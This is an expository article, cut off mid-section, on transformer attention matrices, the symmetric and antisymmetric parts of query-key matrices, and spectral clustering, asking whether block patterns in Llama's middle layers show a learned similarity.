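# What attention patterns in intermediate transformer layers reveal about learned similarity

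## Attention matrices, similarity and the inference in question

Current language models such as GPT and Llama are transformers, a type of neural network. As a transformer processes a text, it computes how much information each piece of the text should take from each earlier piece. These numbers form a table called the attention matrix. Researchers plot these matrices to find out what a network does with its input, and they sometimes see blocks in the plots from a language model's middle layers.

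Suppose a model is given a list of number pairs as plain text, some near (−6, 2) and others near (5, 7), and asked to sort them into two groups. The attention matrix of a middle layer, with one row and one column for each pair, may have high values mostly where the row and column belong to the same group. If the pairs are ordered by group, these values form two blocks. *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (Wang, Ren and Wilson, 2025) shows this pattern for points from two bell-shaped clouds in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, about halfway through the network. The paper interprets it as a sign that the model has learned which data points are alike. Whether an attention pattern can support that interpretation depends on what the numbers in the matrix are and what it would mean for a network to have learned a similarity.

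### What an attention matrix contains

Language models work on tokens, which are short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a number pair such as [3.41, 7.20] takes several. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and language models have kept its main parts. The model first looks up a vector for each token, which is 512 numbers long in the paper's base model. The attention formula has no term for word order, so the model adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. The sum then passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes every token's vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. It holds information about the token's identity and position, along with whatever earlier layers have mixed in from other tokens.

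A layer has two parts. One of them, the feed-forward part, treats each token's vector separately. Attention is the part in which information moves between tokens, and it consists of several heads that run side by side, each with its own weights (eight heads per layer in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues). A head multiplies each hidden state $h_i$ by three matrices, which training has set, and obtains three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value:

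$$q_i = W_Q h_i, \qquad k_i = W_K h_i, \qquad v_i = W_V h_i.$$

To settle how much token $i$ takes from token $j$, the head forms the dot product of the query of $i$ with the key of $j$: it multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the products. It then divides by the square root of $d_k$, the number of components in a key:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{h_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K h_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

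This number is the attention logit. The product $W_Q^{\top} W_K$ in the middle is the query-key matrix, which turns two hidden states into a logit. The division keeps logits moderate. If the components of a query and a key were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d_k$. With the base model's 64 components, its typical magnitude would be around 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that dot products of that size push the next step into a region where training makes little progress.

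The next step is the softmax, which turns the logits of one token into positive shares that sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{\ell \le i} e^{s_{i\ell}}} \quad \text{for } j \le i, \qquad a_{ij} = 0 \quad \text{for } j > i.$$

The share $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, and token $i$ is said to "attend to" token $j$ with that weight. Papers often call it an attention score, but others use that term for the logit. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. A language model produces text one token at a time, so it can use only earlier tokens to predict the next one. In practice, the software sets the logits where $j > i$ to minus infinity, and the softmax turns them into zeros.

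Finally, the head computes the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, and the layer multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds it to the hidden state of token $i$. McCormick (2025) quotes earlier work on transformer circuits that treats this procedure as two largely independent computations, one in which queries and keys determine the attention weights, and another in which the values and that last matrix determine how a token affects any token that attends to it.

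A case with three tokens shows the arithmetic. Let keys have four components, so that $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$, and take

$$k_1 = (2,0,0,0), \quad k_2 = (0,0,1,0), \quad k_3 = (0,0,0,1), \quad q_2 = (0,0,2,0), \quad q_3 = (2,0,2,0).$$

The dot products of $q_3$ with the three keys are 4, 2 and 0, which give logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing by that sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For the second token, only two logits count, 0 and 1, which give weights of 0.27 and 0.73. The first token can attend only to itself, so that weight is 1 whatever its query and key are.

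| | to token 1 | to token 2 | to token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from token 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| from token 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
| from token 3 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

If the three values were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the head would output 14.2 for the third token. The table is this head's attention matrix for this input. Each row sums to one, and the upper triangle is empty. The matrix for a list of number pairs is much larger because every pair spans several tokens. Wang and colleagues therefore average the weights over the heads of a layer and over the tokens of each pair, which leaves one cell for each combination of two number pairs.

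### Similarity relations

A similarity relation is a rule for deciding which items count as alike, and how much, for a particular purpose. Wang and colleagues use the example of a set of animal photographs, which can be divided by colour into orange and white animals or by species into dogs and cats. Both groupings are valid, but an orange cat belongs with other orange animals in the first and with other cats in the second.

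The psychologist Amos Tversky put this dependence into a formula. In his account, which Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, calls the contrast model, two objects $a$ and $b$ have sets of features $A$ and $B$, and their similarity is

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A \setminus B) - \beta f(B \setminus A).$$

The first term counts the features the objects share, and the other two count those that only $a$ has and those that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how salient the features are, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nonnegative constants. If all three constants are 1, and species counts for 3 and colour for 1, an orange cat and a white cat score 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, while an orange cat and an orange dog score 1 − 3 − 3 = −5. If colour counts for 3 and species for 1, the two scores are swapped. So the same formula can give many different similarity relations for the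 same animals, and the choice among them has to be based on something other than the animals themselves.

The other items on view can change which features people use to judge similarity. Tversky asked subjects which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. For a second group, Norway replaced Poland, and 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky's explanation is that people first sort the set into clusters, then give more weight to the features behind those clusters. In a model that receives a whole list at once, the similarity of two items may also depend on the rest of the list.

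*Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) reports a related finding by Barsalou: people judged a snake and a raccoon much more alike when given pets as the context than when given no context. The paper takes seriously the philosopher Nelson Goodman's objection that "A is similar to B" means next to nothing until someone adds in what respect. Any two things share arbitrarily many properties, so counting shared properties can't establish how similar they are. The paper keeps the notion of similarity, arguing that the process of comparing two things does much to determine the relevant respects. The claim that a model has learned similarity is likewise incomplete until it specifies a respect, such as closeness in value for numbers or species for animals.

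Similarity measures in mathematics and statistics usually have two further properties, which come from treating similarity as the reverse of distance. They are symmetric, so that $a$ is as similar to $b$ as $b$ is to $a$, and no item is more similar to another item than it is to itself. Tversky disputed both properties as descriptions of human judgement. His subjects judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea, which the contrast model allows when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ. He also cited recognition experiments in which people identified an object as some other object more often than as itself. An attention matrix usually has neither property. In the table above, the third token's weight on the first is 0.67, the first token's weight on the third is zero, and the third token's weight on itself is only 0.09. Given Tversky's findings, attention may still be related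 to similarity, but anyone who treats the matrix as a table of similarities needs to explain why it differs from the usual measures.

### From blocks to a learned similarity

The idea that attention reflects likeness or relatedness is as old as the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues noted that many of their heads seemed to behave in ways related to the syntactic and semantic structure of sentences. In *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) cite those examples in writing that a trained attention matrix contains weights that indicate semantic relations between words. Wang and colleagues go further, concluding from the blocks among the input data that "the model learns similarity among input data during pretraining", the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. When further training on clustering tasks sharpens the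 blocks, they infer that the model has learned a better similarity function.

Six premises are needed to infer a learned similarity relation from a picture with blocks, and then to infer from that relation what the model does.

1. An attention weight measures similarity. Some authors build this into their description of the mechanism: *Learning to Unknot*, a 2020 paper that applies transformers to knot theory, introduces attention as a similarity measure between query and key. Vaswani and colleagues chose the more careful word "compatibility". A query and a key come from different matrices, and a high dot product between them means that training made one token useful to the other, for which likeness is only one possible reason. In "the cat sat", a verb may attend to its subject without resembling it.

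2. The groups found in attention match known groups. A block that strikes the eye is weak evidence, so researchers extract groups from the matrix with an algorithm, usually spectral clustering, and compare them with the groups from which they generated the data.

3. The groups follow content rather than position. If a prompt lists all of one group before the other, members of a group are also neighbours, and a head that favours nearby tokens will produce blocks out of any content whatever. Wang and colleagues label the axes of their picture by group and do not state in which order the points stood in the prompt. Attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of content, can distort the pattern as well.

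4. The groups come from training. Numbers close in value often begin with the same digits and so share tokens, which means that even a network with random weights starts from related vectors. Repeated attention might also pull tokens together by its own arithmetic. Geshkovski and colleagues study that possibility in a stripped-down transformer that applies one fixed set of weights at every layer.

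5. The groups show the model's similarity relation rather than one of several. Six layers with eight heads each, as in the encoder of the original base model, already give 48 attention matrices for a single input, and current models have many more. One head might group animals by colour and another by species. An analyst who looks through all of them for the known grouping may find it, and would perhaps have found a different one with equal ease.

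6. The model acts on the groups. Attention weights decide how much a token contributes, and the values decide what it contributes. A head can therefore concentrate its weights within groups and still pass on nothing that later layers use to tell the groups apart. To test this premise, researchers have to interfere with the pattern and see whether the output changes.

The evidence needed depends on how the attention clusters are used. Someone who wants to sort data, and has found that the groups in attention match known groups on similar data, can use the matrix as a clustering tool without knowing whether training or the layout of the prompt produced the match, although a tool that depends on layout will fail if the items are reordered. Claiming that a model has learned a similarity relation requires ruling out position and architecture as sources of the blocks and specifying the respect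 in which the items count as alike. Explaining the model's answers requires evidence that the pattern affects them, which agreement between blocks and labels cannot provide, however close it is.

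## When an attention weight measures similarity

Whether an attention weight measures similarity depends on the head's query-key matrix, $M = W_Q^{\top} W_K$. The attention logit is $h_i^{\top} M h_j$ divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Before scaling, this is a bilinear form, meaning it is linear in each of the two hidden states separately, and it equals the ordinary dot product when $M$ is the identity matrix. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) point out in *The underlying structures of self-attention* that, unlike the dot product, this form need not be symmetric or positive definite. Swapping the two tokens can therefore change the result, and a hidden state can have a negative product with itself.

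If $M$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, there is a matrix $B$ with $M = B^{\top} B$, and the form becomes $(B h_i) \cdot (B h_j)$. The head applies the same map to both hidden states, so its logits measure their similarity in the respects $B$ preserves. The architecture of an ordinary head does not force $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to match.

### The symmetric and antisymmetric parts

Every square matrix is the sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric matrix, and there is only one way to split it:

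$$M = M_S + M_A, \qquad M_S = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^{\top}), \qquad M_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^{\top}).$$

Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, spell out what each part does to a logit when the two tokens trade places:

$$h_i^{\top} M_S h_j = h_j^{\top} M_S h_i, \qquad h_i^{\top} M_A h_j = -\,h_j^{\top} M_A h_i.$$

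The symmetric part contributes equally in both directions. The antisymmetric part adds to one direction exactly what it subtracts from the other, and it contributes nothing to a token's logit with itself. Take

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with hidden states $x = (1,0)$ and $y = (0,1)$. From $x$ to $y$ the form gives 2, and from $y$ to $x$ it gives 0. The symmetric part supplies 1 each time, and the antisymmetric part supplies 1 and then −1.

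The sums of squared entries of $M_S$ and $M_A$ add up to that of $M$, so a researcher can calculate what share of a head's matrix is symmetric. The baseline is about half, the share in a large random matrix. Researchers have to measure symmetry from the head's weights. A decoder's attention matrix is not enough, because the causal mask removes one of the two logits to be compared for any two tokens. Spectral measures on a symmetrised matrix cannot recover the direction either.

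### Three query-key matrices

Suppose first that $M$ is the identity. A token then gives most weight to tokens whose hidden states point the same way as its own. If the items of one group have similar hidden states, the attention matrix shows blocks, and those blocks do reflect likeness. Length matters too, however, because

$$h_i \cdot h_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|h_i|^2 + |h_j|^2 - |h_i - h_j|^2\right).$$

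If two tokens are equally far from $h_i$, the one with the longer vector gets the higher logit. A real head also cannot have the full identity as its query-key matrix, because the rank of $M$ is at most $d_k$. In the original base transformer, a head can at best act as the identity on 64 of the 512 dimensions, and differences between tokens in the other 448 then don't affect the logit. The head therefore measures similarity only in some respects, as we would expect from Goodman's objection.

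Changing the query-key matrix from the identity to minus the identity reverses the sign of every logit. Each token then gives the most weight to the tokens least like it. In a list with two groups, the high weights link tokens in different groups, so a method that clusters strongly linked items would mix the groups. Minus the identity is symmetric, so symmetry alone does not make a logit a measure of similarity. The signs of the eigenvalues also matter. The eigenvalues are all 1 for the identity and all −1 for its negative. A symmetric matrix with eigenvalues of both signs raises the logit for similarity along some directions and lowers it along others.

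The third matrix sends adjectives to nouns. Take the sentence "The car is red and the house is old", reduced to the words car, red, house and old in that order. Let each hidden state have four components. The first marks adjectives, the second marks nouns, and the last two mark which of the two things the word is about:

$$\text{car} = (0,2,1,0), \quad \text{red} = (2,0,1,0), \quad \text{house} = (0,2,0,1), \quad \text{old} = (2,0,0,1).$$

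By dot product, the word most like "red" is "old", with 4, against 1 for "car" and 0 for "house". Now let the head compute

$$h_i^{\top} M h_j = h_{i1} h_{j2} + 4\,(h_{i3} h_{j3} + h_{i4} h_{j4}).$$

The first term is large when an adjective looks for a noun, and the second when both words are about the same thing. With $d_k = 4$, dividing by 2 and applying the softmax gives these attention weights:

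| | to car | to red | to house | to old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from car | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| from red | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| from house | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0 |
| from old | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

After symmetrisation, the link between "car" and "red" is 0.44 and that between "house" and "old" is 0.39. No other pair of words has a link above about 0.05. Clustering would therefore return {car, red} and {house, old}, although the hidden states of the two adjectives are much more similar to each other than to those of the nouns they describe. The clusters correctly match each adjective to its noun, but an analyst would be wrong to read them as groups of similar words.

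Making the matrix symmetric would not make the attention weight a measure of similarity. If nouns also attended to adjectives, the logit between "red" and "old" would still be zero, and each adjective would still attend to its noun. The part of the matrix that handles word class would then have eigenvalues 1 and −1, so an adjective and a noun would get a higher logit than two words of the same class. A list of number pairs is less prone to this problem than running text, because every pair plays the same role. The problem can still arise within a pair, since its tokens have different functions, such as digits, commas and brackets.

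### What the softmax adds

Saponati and colleagues prove that the softmax keeps the order of the logits within each row of the attention matrix. The difference between two logits in a row also equals the logarithm of the ratio of their weights. One can therefore use either weights or logits to find which earlier item a given item matches best.

Attention weights from different rows can't be compared directly as measures of similarity, because each weight is a share of its own row's total. Suppose a list alternates between two groups, and a head gives a logit of 2 to every pair from the same group, including an item with itself, and 0 to every other pair. The third item then gives the first item a weight of 0.47. The twenty-first item gives the first item only 0.08, although the logit is the same, because eleven items, rather than two, share the attention given to their group.

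The softmax makes the attention matrix asymmetric even when the logits are symmetric and there is no mask. Suppose five tightly clustered items have logits of 3 with themselves and each other, and an outlier has a logit of 2 with itself and 1 with each of the five. The outlier gives each cluster member a weight of 0.13 but receives 0.03 from each. Because the outlier's weights must add up to one, 65% of its attention goes to a cluster it barely resembles. A clustering method that treats weights as similarities will record these as fairly strong links.

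One further effect follows from the formula for the dot product above. A term that is the same for the whole row cancels in the softmax, so with the identity as query-key matrix the weight is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{|h_j|^2}{2\sqrt{d_k}}\right) \exp\!\left(-\frac{|h_i - h_j|^2}{2\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

The first factor depends only on the token that receives the attention, and it raises that token's column in every row. The second factor falls with distance, as a similarity should. So even with the most favourable query-key matrix, the weights reflect both how similar two tokens are and how prominent the attended token is overall.

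### Attention as a kernel

The best-developed case for calling attention a similarity comes from statistics. A kernel smoother estimates a quantity at one point by averaging its known values at other points. The weights come from a kernel, a function that measures how alike two points are. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, observed that attention has this form:

$$\sum_{j \le i} \frac{k(h_i, h_j)}{\sum_{\ell \le i} k(h_i, h_\ell)}\, v_j, \qquad k(h_i, h_j) = \exp\!\left(\frac{h_i^{\top} M h_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

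Attention averages value vectors exactly as a kernel smoother averages known values. The hidden states are the points, the value vectors are the known values at those points, and the exponential of the logit is the kernel.

In the usual sense, a kernel must be symmetric and positive semi-definite, meaning that the table of its values for any set of points has no negative eigenvalues. These two conditions guarantee that the points can be placed in some space where the kernel is a dot product, and they justify treating it as a similarity. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their definition drops both conditions. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) goes further with a theorem that dot-product attention can learn any asymmetric indefinite kernel, where "indefinite" means that eigenvalues of both signs can occur. Under such a loose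 definition, which the adjective-to-noun head also meets, the fact that attention weights come from a kernel does not imply that they measure similarity.

Tsai and colleagues also tested the strict conditions by setting $W_Q = W_K$ for the part of the input that carries content, which makes the query-key matrix symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. On German-to-English translation, the standard exponential kernel scored 33.98 BLEU (overlap with human translations; higher is better) with separate matrices and 33.78 with a shared one. On predicting the text of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity (lower is better) was 24.10 with separate matrices and 24.01 with a shared one. A kernel based directly on distance did about as well with either separate or shared matrices.

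So a transformer can manage these tasks with heads that compare content symmetrically. That does not show that heads with two separate matrices learn to do so, since models can perform equally well with different solutions. The symmetric models also had other ways to represent direction. The language model, for example, kept its causal mask and treated position asymmetrically. *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection* (Mehta, 2025), a purely theoretical paper, argues that a symmetric operator on word identities cannot tell "the bank approved the loan" from "the loan approved the bank", and that language therefore calls for separate queries and keys. The premise is right for word identities alone, but the results of Tsai and colleagues partly answer the argument by suggesting that a model can get word order from elsewhere.

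### Encoders and decoders

Encoders such as BERT learn to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, while decoders such as GPT and Llama learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Saponati and colleagues argue that learning to fill in hidden words pushes query-key matrices towards symmetry, and that learning to predict the next token does not.

The argument follows the training updates. When token $j$ helps to predict token $i$, training adds a multiple of the matrix $h_i h_j^{\top}$ to $M$. If training uses context from both sides, $i$ can also help to predict $j$, which adds a multiple of the transpose, $h_j h_i^{\top}$. If the two multiples are about equal, their sum is nearly symmetric. A decoder never uses a later token to predict an earlier one, so the second term is missing. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the multiples are roughly equal. Encoder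 training also hides only about 15 to 30% of tokens, and by the paper's estimate only about a quarter of the updates come in such matching pairs.

The measurements mostly agree with the prediction. Saponati and colleagues use a symmetry score that compares the squared entries of the two parts:

$$\frac{\|M_S\|^2 - \|M_A\|^2}{\|M\|^2}.$$

The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for an antisymmetric one and close to 0 for a large random one. (The paper's formula has an extra factor of 2, which is inconsistent with its stated range of −1 to 1. If the published values include that factor, they should be halved.) Among encoders, the median over layers is 0.51 for BERT-base and 0.72 for ALBERT-base. Among decoders, it is 0.15 for GPT-2 and 0.00 for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. However, the score does not completely separate encoders from decoders, since the recent encoder ModernBERT-base scores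 0.18, about the same as GPT-2-medium at 0.17.

Published models differ in more than their training task, so the paper's own training runs are better evidence for the cause. Saponati and colleagues trained the same 12-layer architecture once as an encoder and once as a decoder. Both started with a symmetry score of about zero. The encoder became clearly more symmetric, while the decoder gained almost no symmetry and developed strongly antisymmetric matrices in its middle layers. Symmetry also seems to help encoders. Initializing them with $W_K = W_Q$ lowered the final loss in five of six comparisons, and one 4-layer model reached the ordinary model's final loss in about a quarter of the training time.

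These results weaken the case for reading attention in a decoder's middle layers as a table of similarities, and the score of 0.00 is for the base version of the Llama model in which Wang and colleagues found their blocks. But a score of zero, which a random matrix also gets, means that the symmetric and antisymmetric parts are equal in size, so the symmetric part is still present. The score is also computed for a whole layer, by adding together the query-key matrices of all its heads. A layer with a few symmetric heads and many directional ones could score near zero, so the heads have to be tested individually.

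### Symmetric and directional heads

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) compares the query-key matrix of each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small with that head's behaviour on text and on repeated random sequences. Three kinds of behaviour matter here. In the phrase "red car, red", a duplicate-token head at the second "red" attends to the first "red". An induction head at the same position attends to "car", the token that followed the first "red", which helps the model continue a repeated sequence. A previous-token head attends to the token immediately before the current one.

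For each matrix, Li computed the size of the antisymmetric part relative to the whole, $\|M_A\| / \|M\|$, which is about 0.71 for random matrices. A second measure is the positive eigenvalues' share of the total magnitude of all eigenvalues, which is high for a matrix that matches like with like. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the strength of each behaviour.

| | Previous-token | Duplicate-token | Induction |
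|---|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric share | +0.47 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| Positive eigenvalue share | −0.63 | +0.59 | +0.57 |

Duplicate-token heads, the clearest case of attending to similar things, tend to have symmetric matrices with positive eigenvalues, while previous-token heads tend to be directional. On real text, the asymmetry of a head's logits rises with the antisymmetric share of its matrix (correlation 0.66), so the measure reflects more than parts of the weights that real text doesn't use. But the correlations are moderate, and a head's matrix is only a rough guide to what it does.

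The induction heads were symmetric, although Li had preregistered the prediction that they would be directional, which seems natural for heads that attend to what came next. Li's explanation is that induction takes two heads. An earlier previous-token head first adds to the hidden state of "car" the information that "red" came before it. The induction head then only has to match the current token, "red", with that information, so it compares two representations of the same token. In support, Li measured how strongly each induction head's query-key matrix overlaps with the output of every earlier head. For all three induction heads tested in GPT-2, the same well-known previous-token head ranked first among 60 to 72 candidates. This is good evidence that the two kinds of head work together, but weaker evidence that their cooperation causes the symmetry.

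Induction heads complicate the first premise in a way that symmetry measures cannot detect. Their matrices look like those of similarity heads, yet they link "red" to "car", which are no more alike than any other adjective and noun. The head matches "red" with a trace of an earlier "red" that a previous layer left in the hidden state of "car". By the middle layers, hidden states contain many such traces, so a head can match similar content even when the two tokens it links have little in common.

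Li also removed one part of the matrix at a time, separately for each head. Keeping only the antisymmetric part raised the model's loss by a total of 2.60 across all heads, compared with 0.39 for keeping only the symmetric part. By this measure, GPT-2 depends far more on the symmetric part. But some heads need both parts. Removing the antisymmetric part from one induction head raised the loss on repeated sequences from 0.21 to 1.77. None of Li's summary measures predicted which heads would be affected.

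Reciprocal attention may also reflect association instead of likeness. Tiwari and colleagues weakened the strongest components of either the symmetric or the antisymmetric part in the middle layers of three models that describe images, then counted the objects in the descriptions that were not in the image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, editing the symmetric part lowered the error score from 31.44 to 29.53, while editing the antisymmetric part left it almost unchanged at 31.60. The other two models barely improved with the symmetric edit. The paper describes the symmetric part as mutual content similarity, but it attributes such errors to the model's learned associations between objects that occur together. A symmetric matrix can link a fork and a plate, which occur together but are not alike, as easily as it links two forks.

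### Position inside the comparison

Symmetric heads can match positions as well as content. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the hidden state, and if neighbouring positions have similar vectors, a head can find the previous token by matching them. The mask removes the next token, which would otherwise match just as well. Li finds signs of this in GPT-2 and two other models with learned position vectors. Although previous-token heads in GPT-2 are directional on the whole, the strongest ones in all three models have matrices that resemble those of content-matching heads. A head with a positive, fairly symmetric matrix may therefore measure only similarity of position in the text.

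Llama models instead use rotary position embedding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the logit depends on how far apart the two tokens are. In effect, the head has a different query-key matrix for each distance, and $M$ is only the matrix for distance zero. Li tested two Pythia models and Llama-3-8B, which all use rotary embedding, and found that their strongest previous-token heads have eigenvalues with large imaginary parts, which a symmetric matrix cannot have.

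In such models, attention can be directional even when $M$ is symmetric. Li trained small two-layer transformers with a penalty that made $M$ almost perfectly symmetric. With rotary embedding, they still developed previous-token heads, whose preference for the preceding token was indistinguishable from that of heads trained without the penalty, though learning took about 1.7 times as long. A symmetry score of $M$ for a Llama layer therefore omits the part of the logit that changes with distance, and neither a high nor a low score would establish what the layer's attention weights measure. The matrix in which Wang and colleagues found blocks is also an average over 32 heads. The blocks could come from a few heads that match content while the others attend by position, or from heads that link items for reasons other than similarity.

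## How spectral clustering is applied to an attention matrix

Blocks are easy to see once someone who knows the groups has sorted the rows and columns of the matrix by group. To test whether the attention weights alone are enough to recover the groups, Wang and colleagues use spectral clustering, an algorithm that groups items using only a table of how strongly every two items are linked. If the items are number pairs, for example, the algorithm doesn't use the numbers themselves.

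### From links to groups

The table is the affinity matrix $W$. Its entry $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between items $i$ and $j$, which cannot be negative and must be the same in both directions. One can picture the items as points joined by lines of different thickness, which mathematicians call a weighted graph. von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, describes several versions of the algorithm. The one she recommends finds $k$ groups as follows:

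1. Add up the links of each item. The total, $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$, is the item's degree. Put the degrees on the diagonal of an otherwise empty matrix $D$.
2. Form the graph Laplacian, $L = D - W$, and divide each row by the item's degree. The result is the normalised Laplacian, $L_{\mathrm{rw}} = D^{-1}L = I - D^{-1}W$.
3. Compute the $k$ eigenvectors of $L_{\mathrm{rw}}$ with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor.
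4. Write these eigenvectors side by side as columns. Each item now has a row of $k$ numbers, which serve as its new coordinates.
5. Group the rows with k-means. This method places $k$ centres among the rows, assigns each row to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its rows, and repeats the last two operations until nothing changes.

A simpler version uses the plain Laplacian $L$ and skips the division in step 2.

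The eigenvectors carry information about groups because of an identity that holds for any way of giving each item $i$ a number $f_i$:

$$f^{\top} L f = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2.$$

The sum is small when strongly linked items have similar numbers. It is zero when all items have the same number, so a constant vector is always an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. If the items form $k$ groups with no links between them, the sum is zero whenever all items within each group have the same number, even if that number differs between groups, so the eigenvalue 0 occurs $k$ times. All members of a group then have identical rows in step 4, and k-means can easily separate the groups. Weak links between the groups make the rows within a group differ slightly, but k-means can still separate the groups.

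### The normalised cut

Real groups usually have links between them, so the algorithm needs a standard for a good division. The obvious one is the cut, the total strength of the links that run between group $G$ and group $H$. But the division with the smallest cut often just separates one weakly linked item from all the others. The normalised cut corrects for this by comparing the cut with the volume of each group, which is the sum of its members' degrees:

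$$\mathrm{Ncut}(G,H) = \frac{\mathrm{cut}(G,H)}{\mathrm{vol}(G)} + \frac{\mathrm{cut}(G,H)}{\mathrm{vol}(H)}.$$

The formula can also be interpreted as a random walk, in which a walker moves from item to item and chooses each link with probability proportional to its strength. In the long run, the first fraction is the probability that a walker in $G$ steps to $H$, and the second is the probability that a walker in $H$ steps to $G$. A low normalised cut means that the walker seldom changes groups.

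Finding the smallest normalised cut by trial is hopeless for all but short lists. Fifty items allow about 560 trillion divisions into two groups, and the problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem instead. It starts by writing a division as a vector with only two values:

$$f_i = \sqrt{\mathrm{vol}(H)/\mathrm{vol}(G)} \ \text{ for } i \in G, \qquad f_i = -\sqrt{\mathrm{vol}(G)/\mathrm{vol}(H)} \ \text{ for } i \in H.$$

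For such a vector, $f^{\top} L f$ equals the normalised cut times the volume of the whole graph, so minimising one minimises the other. The easier problem lets the entries be any real numbers, as long as $f^{\top} D f$ keeps the same value and the degree-weighted sum of the entries stays zero. Its solution is the eigenvector of $L_{\mathrm{rw}}$ with the second-smallest eigenvalue, which any standard linear algebra program can compute. Splitting the entries by sign, or running k-means on them, then gives the two groups.

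*Graph Signal Processing* (2019) checks this shortcut on a graph with eight points, few enough to try all 127 ways of dividing them into two groups. The best division separates the first four points from the last four. The second eigenvector's entries are positive for the first four points (0.13 to 0.37) and negative for the last four (−0.58 to −0.31), so dividing the points by sign gives the same result.

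However, the shortcut does not guarantee a good solution. Von Luxburg describes ladder-shaped graphs with some rungs missing. Other researchers proved that the plain version always cuts these graphs lengthwise. With 400 points, it cuts 100 links, although cutting two would also give equal halves. She says the method is popular because it is easy to compute, not because of the quality of its solutions.

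The plain Laplacian leads to a similar shortcut for a measure that divides the cut by the number of items in each group instead of the volume. That measure penalises links between groups but does not reward strong links within them. *Consistency of spectral clustering* (2008) also favours the normalised version on statistical grounds, because its eigenvectors converge as the data grow, while some eigenvectors of the plain Laplacian can be misleading. According to *Community detection in graphs* (2009), the choice hardly matters if all degrees are similar. Degrees in an attention graph may differ, since an attention sink can have a much higher degree than the other items.

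### The eigengap

The algorithm needs the number of groups, $k$, in advance. If $k is unknown, the eigengap heuristic can estimate it from the eigenvalues. With $k$ unconnected groups, the first $k$ eigenvalues are zero and the next is positive, so the heuristic chooses $k$ such that the first $k$ eigenvalues are small and the next is much larger.

A large eigengap also makes the result more reliable. Let $E$ be the change that the links between groups make to the Laplacian. Under the Davis–Kahan theorem, the space spanned by the first $k$ eigenvectors moves from its ideal position by at most $\|E\|/\delta$, where $\delta$ is roughly the eigengap. This bound is useless if the eigengap is small compared with $\|E\|$.

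Von Luxburg illustrates the heuristic by drawing numbers from four bell-shaped distributions and linking each number only to its ten nearest neighbours. When the distributions are well separated, four eigenvalues lie near zero and the fifth is clearly higher. The gap between the fourth and fifth shrinks as the distributions widen, and it disappears once they overlap so much that a person could not count them in a histogram either.

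Attention is a harder case because the softmax gives every earlier token some weight, so every pair of items has a link. Suppose there are two groups of $m$ items, with links of strength $w$ within groups and $b$ between them. Each item has degree $d = (m-1)w + mb$. The second eigenvalue is $2mb/d$, and all later ones are $1 + w/d$. The gap after the second eigenvalue is larger than the gap after the first only if $w > 3b$. If $w = 2b$, the largest gap comes after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single group, but the algorithm still finds both groups without error when the number of groups is set to two.

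### Preparing a causal attention matrix

A language model's attention matrix can't be used directly as an affinity matrix, because it has a row for each token instead of each item, each head has its own matrix, and the causal mask leaves the upper triangle empty. Its eigenvalues don't help, because the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, which here depend only on how much each token attends to itself. Wang and colleagues therefore process a layer's matrices in five steps.

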